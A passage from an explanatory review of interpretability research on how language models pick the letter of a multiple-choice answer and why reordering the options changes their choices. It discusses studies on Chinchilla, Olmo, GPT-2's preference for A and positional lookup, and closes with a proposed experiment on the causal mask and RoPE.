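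A model that answers a multiple-choice question has tokens after the list too, and it needs to produce only one letter. Alur and colleagues say that sorting is sufficient for order invariance, but it isn't necessary. The readout token can attend to every option, so it could pick the same text from each order without the model revising any earlier state. The theorem shows that causal models can't go back and rearrange the early part of a list once they have read the rest, but it doesn't prove that they must be sensitive to the order of options.

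### From the right text to the right letter

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, turns an answer into its letter. They used MMLU subjects on which the model did well. Since each attention head and feedforward block adds its output to the readout token's state, the researchers could calculate how much each one contributed directly to the correct letter's score.

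Researchers found that 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 feedforward blocks) supplied 80% of the positive contributions. When they copied the outputs of all 45 from a run with a different correct letter, the model mostly switched to that letter.

In the planet question, the process they describe would work roughly like this. Some heads, called "content gatherers", attend from the readout token to the text "Saturn" and bring information about it into the readout token's state. "Correct letter" heads then use this information to form a query, attend to the letter B and copy it to the output.

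The causal mask limits how the second step can work. In "B. Saturn", the letter comes before the planet, so the state of "B" can't contain anything about Saturn, and a head can't find the right letter by matching the planet's name. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the query and key instead encode the item's number, so that a query for the second item matches the second letter.

To test this, they compressed the queries and keys of these heads to three dimensions, which left performance on ordinary questions unchanged. They then replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters. If the three dimensions encoded only an item's place, the compressed heads should have worked as well as before, but they recovered only a third to a half of the difference in loss between right and wrong targets. The signal therefore seems to track both an option's place and the familiar letters. It probably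 doesn't encode a token's position in the whole prompt, since copying between prompts of different lengths still worked.

One head may use a method that depends more directly on order. The state of each letter can contain information about the options before it, so a head could ignore letters that come after the correct option and attend more strongly to each remaining letter the more wrong options precede it. In the planet list, the head would choose B, because B follows one wrong option and comes just before the right one, while C and D come after the right one. Lieberum and colleagues consider it plausible that a head in layer 30 does something similar. Such a head would give the correct letter in every order if the model recognised every wrong option, but the effect of misjudging Jupiter would depend on whether it was at the top or the bottom of the list.

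Other heads attended mostly to one fixed letter, whichever answer was correct, and most feedforward blocks favoured one or two letters when those were correct. Components like these could help produce the label priors that researchers measure in models' outputs, but Lieberum and colleagues didn't test this.

### Place first, letter later

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, looked for the layers in which three smaller open models select an answer. They moved the correct text from one option to another, such as from A to B, and copied the readout token's state from one run into the other, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the state after layer 24 was enough to change the answer from A to B. One attention head in that layer caused most of the change. The letter's score rose in later layers, where a few heads separated the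 right letter from the others and the feedforward blocks raised the scores of all four letters.

This test changes the answer's position and letter together, but a second comparison helps separate them. When Wiegreffe and colleagues kept the correct answer in the same position but changed the labels from letters to digits, the decisive layer was 29 instead of 24. They tentatively suggest that layer 24 encodes the answer's position and layer 29 encodes its label.

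Tests with unusual labels further support this order of events. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, the middle layers of Olmo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. The model switched to the correct labels only at layer 29. The small Qwen 2.5 model behaved similarly. An early state thus seems to represent "the second option", for which B is the default label.

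Wiegreffe and colleagues also used a simple task to test Olmo 7B throughout its training. The prompt gives away the answer, and the model only has to find its letter. Accuracy rose from chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, and the gap between the scores of the right and wrong letters kept growing long after that. If an option's position kept shifting the scores by the same amount, it would change fewer answers as this gap grew.

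### Components that favour A

GPT-2, a family of models from 2019, has a much cruder problem. In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) tested it on questions whose correct answer was never A. GPT-2 Large still chose A on 97.6% to 100% of the questions in each of five datasets, and it mostly chose A even when the options were random words.

Li and Gao looked for components that raised the score of A above that of the correct letter, and found a few vectors in late feedforward layers. When they applied the model's output matrix to one such vector in GPT-2 Large, the most favoured tokens were "A" and words or fragments that begin with it. This looks like a preference for the letter itself. But some attention heads also attended more to the A in the prompt than to the correct letter. Because A was always the first option, the experiments don't show whether these heads would attend to the letter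 or to the first position if A were listed elsewhere.

To remove the bias, Li and Gao subtracted the direction that raises A from the vectors and added eight times the direction that raises another letter. Several models then got nearly every question right, but this is much less impressive than it looks because the added direction seems to be that of the correct letter, which would supply the answer whatever the model knew. Swapping the attention that a head gives to A and to the correct letter also requires knowing the answer, and it worked well in only one case. In GPT-2 Medium, it corrected over 90% of the answers on one two-option task but fewer than 2% on CommonsenseQA.

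In *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options* (2025), Choi and colleagues proposed removing nodes, a different kind of edit. They also introduced a measure that, according to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (Tang, Duan and Cai, 2026), compares how often a model chooses each letter with how often that letter is correct. A better score would mean that the model spreads its answers more fairly over the letters, but nearly all the flips could remain, as with PriDe.

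### Finding an item by its place

A lettered list pairs each letter with a text. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how models look up one member of a pair from the other, in prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A model could use the fact that pie is in the second pair to fetch the name from there (the positional mechanism), search for the pair that contains the word from the question (the lexical mechanism), or follow a pointer directly to the answer (the reflexive mechanism).

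To tell these apart, they built two prompts for each test and copied the readout token's state from the second into the first:

| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Second prompt | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

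After the copy, the model outputs "jam" if it has stored "second pair", "ale" if it has stored "Ann", and "pie" if it has stored a pointer to "pie".

With 20 pairs, place determined nearly all the answers at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring pairs, which suggests that the model represented place only approximately. The other two mechanisms partly made up for this. A formula that combined all three reproduced the models' probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only exact place reached 0.44, slightly worse than assuming that every answer is equally likely.

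The causal mask limits which mechanism a model can use. In "Tim loves tea", the state of "Tim" can't contain "tea", which comes later, so a search for "tea" can't find it there. When the wanted item came first in its pair, the models relied on the pointer instead. "B. Saturn" has the same form, with the wanted letter before the text. However, Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't test lettered options, and models may have separate mechanisms for such a common format.

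A model can look up an item by its position without being biased. If Saturn moves from second to third and the model stores the new position correctly, it answers C instead of B but still chooses the same planet. Its choice changes only if the stored position is wrong or too imprecise. Earlier studies found that position alone explains the lookup well in lists of two or three pairs, so four options may be too few for much confusion. In a list of 50 or 150, imprecise information about positions in the middle could be one reason reordering causes more errors.

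### A place chosen before the options exist

Models can also favour certain positions when they write the options themselves. Tang and colleagues asked 15 models to write multiple-choice questions with four options and the correct answer. Llama models most often put the correct answer at A on two of the three tasks. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favoured B, Gemini models favoured B and C, and almost every model avoided D. When the researchers removed the letters, the correct answer moved towards the first position, so the letters had partly suppressed a preference for the start of the list.

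In the open models, the researchers trained probes on internal states from the question, before the model had written any options. The probes predicted the position of the correct answer better than chance, usually most accurately at the end of the question. Some of this accuracy may come from the topic. Llama 3.2 3B placed its answers very unevenly in history questions and quite evenly in biology, so under the ordinary prompt a probe that detected only the subject could predict the position with some accuracy. The main probing experiment used a prompt that asked for balanced answers, which may have reduced this problem without removing it.

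Tang and colleagues found better evidence that the states matter by changing them directly. They took 200 questions for which Llama 3.2 3B had put the answer at A. While the model processed the question, they added the average difference between states that led to B and states that led to A. With the best settings, 22.2% of the answers moved to B, compared with 8–10% for random changes of the same size. The added difference affects more than the answer's position, because sometimes the question changed too. In one example, a question about the world's largest desert, with the Sahara at A, became a question about the largest continent, with Asia at B.

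The model creates the order here, so we can learn little from the results about how it reacts when someone else reorders the options. But part of its preference for a position existed before there were any options to attend to one another.

### Following a single flip

None of these studies traces how the mask or the positional encoding leads a model to choose a different text when the options are reordered. Ok and Lee change the mask and measure the answer, but they move the passage rather than the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues compare runs in which the correct text has changed places, but they use only questions that the model gets right both times. They therefore trace how the model switches to the correct text's new letter, not how order changes which text it chooses. Lieberum and colleagues likewise chose subjects in which Chinchilla does well. In both cases, the components that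 produce a correct answer may not be the ones that determine the choice when the model only slightly favors one option.

Existing methods would be enough for a more complete test. Suppose a model prefers Saturn by a margin of 0.2 when "A. Jupiter" is listed above "B. Saturn", but prefers Jupiter by 0.1 when the two lines are swapped. Each option keeps its letter, so a label prior alone can't explain the change. An experimenter could copy the states of both options from the first run into the second. RoPE rotates the queries and keys anew in every layer, so the copied states would keep their content but be rotated according to their new positions. If this raised Saturn's margin from −0.1 to 0.15, the content of the states would account for 0.25 of the total shift of 0.3. The remaining 0.05 would have to come from elsewhere, such as the options' distances from the readout token.

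Those states can differ because of the mask or because of the positional encoding in earlier layers. Repeating both runs with shared position numbers but an ordinary causal mask would help separate the two causes, though a model that wasn't trained with shared position numbers might respond to them in other ways.
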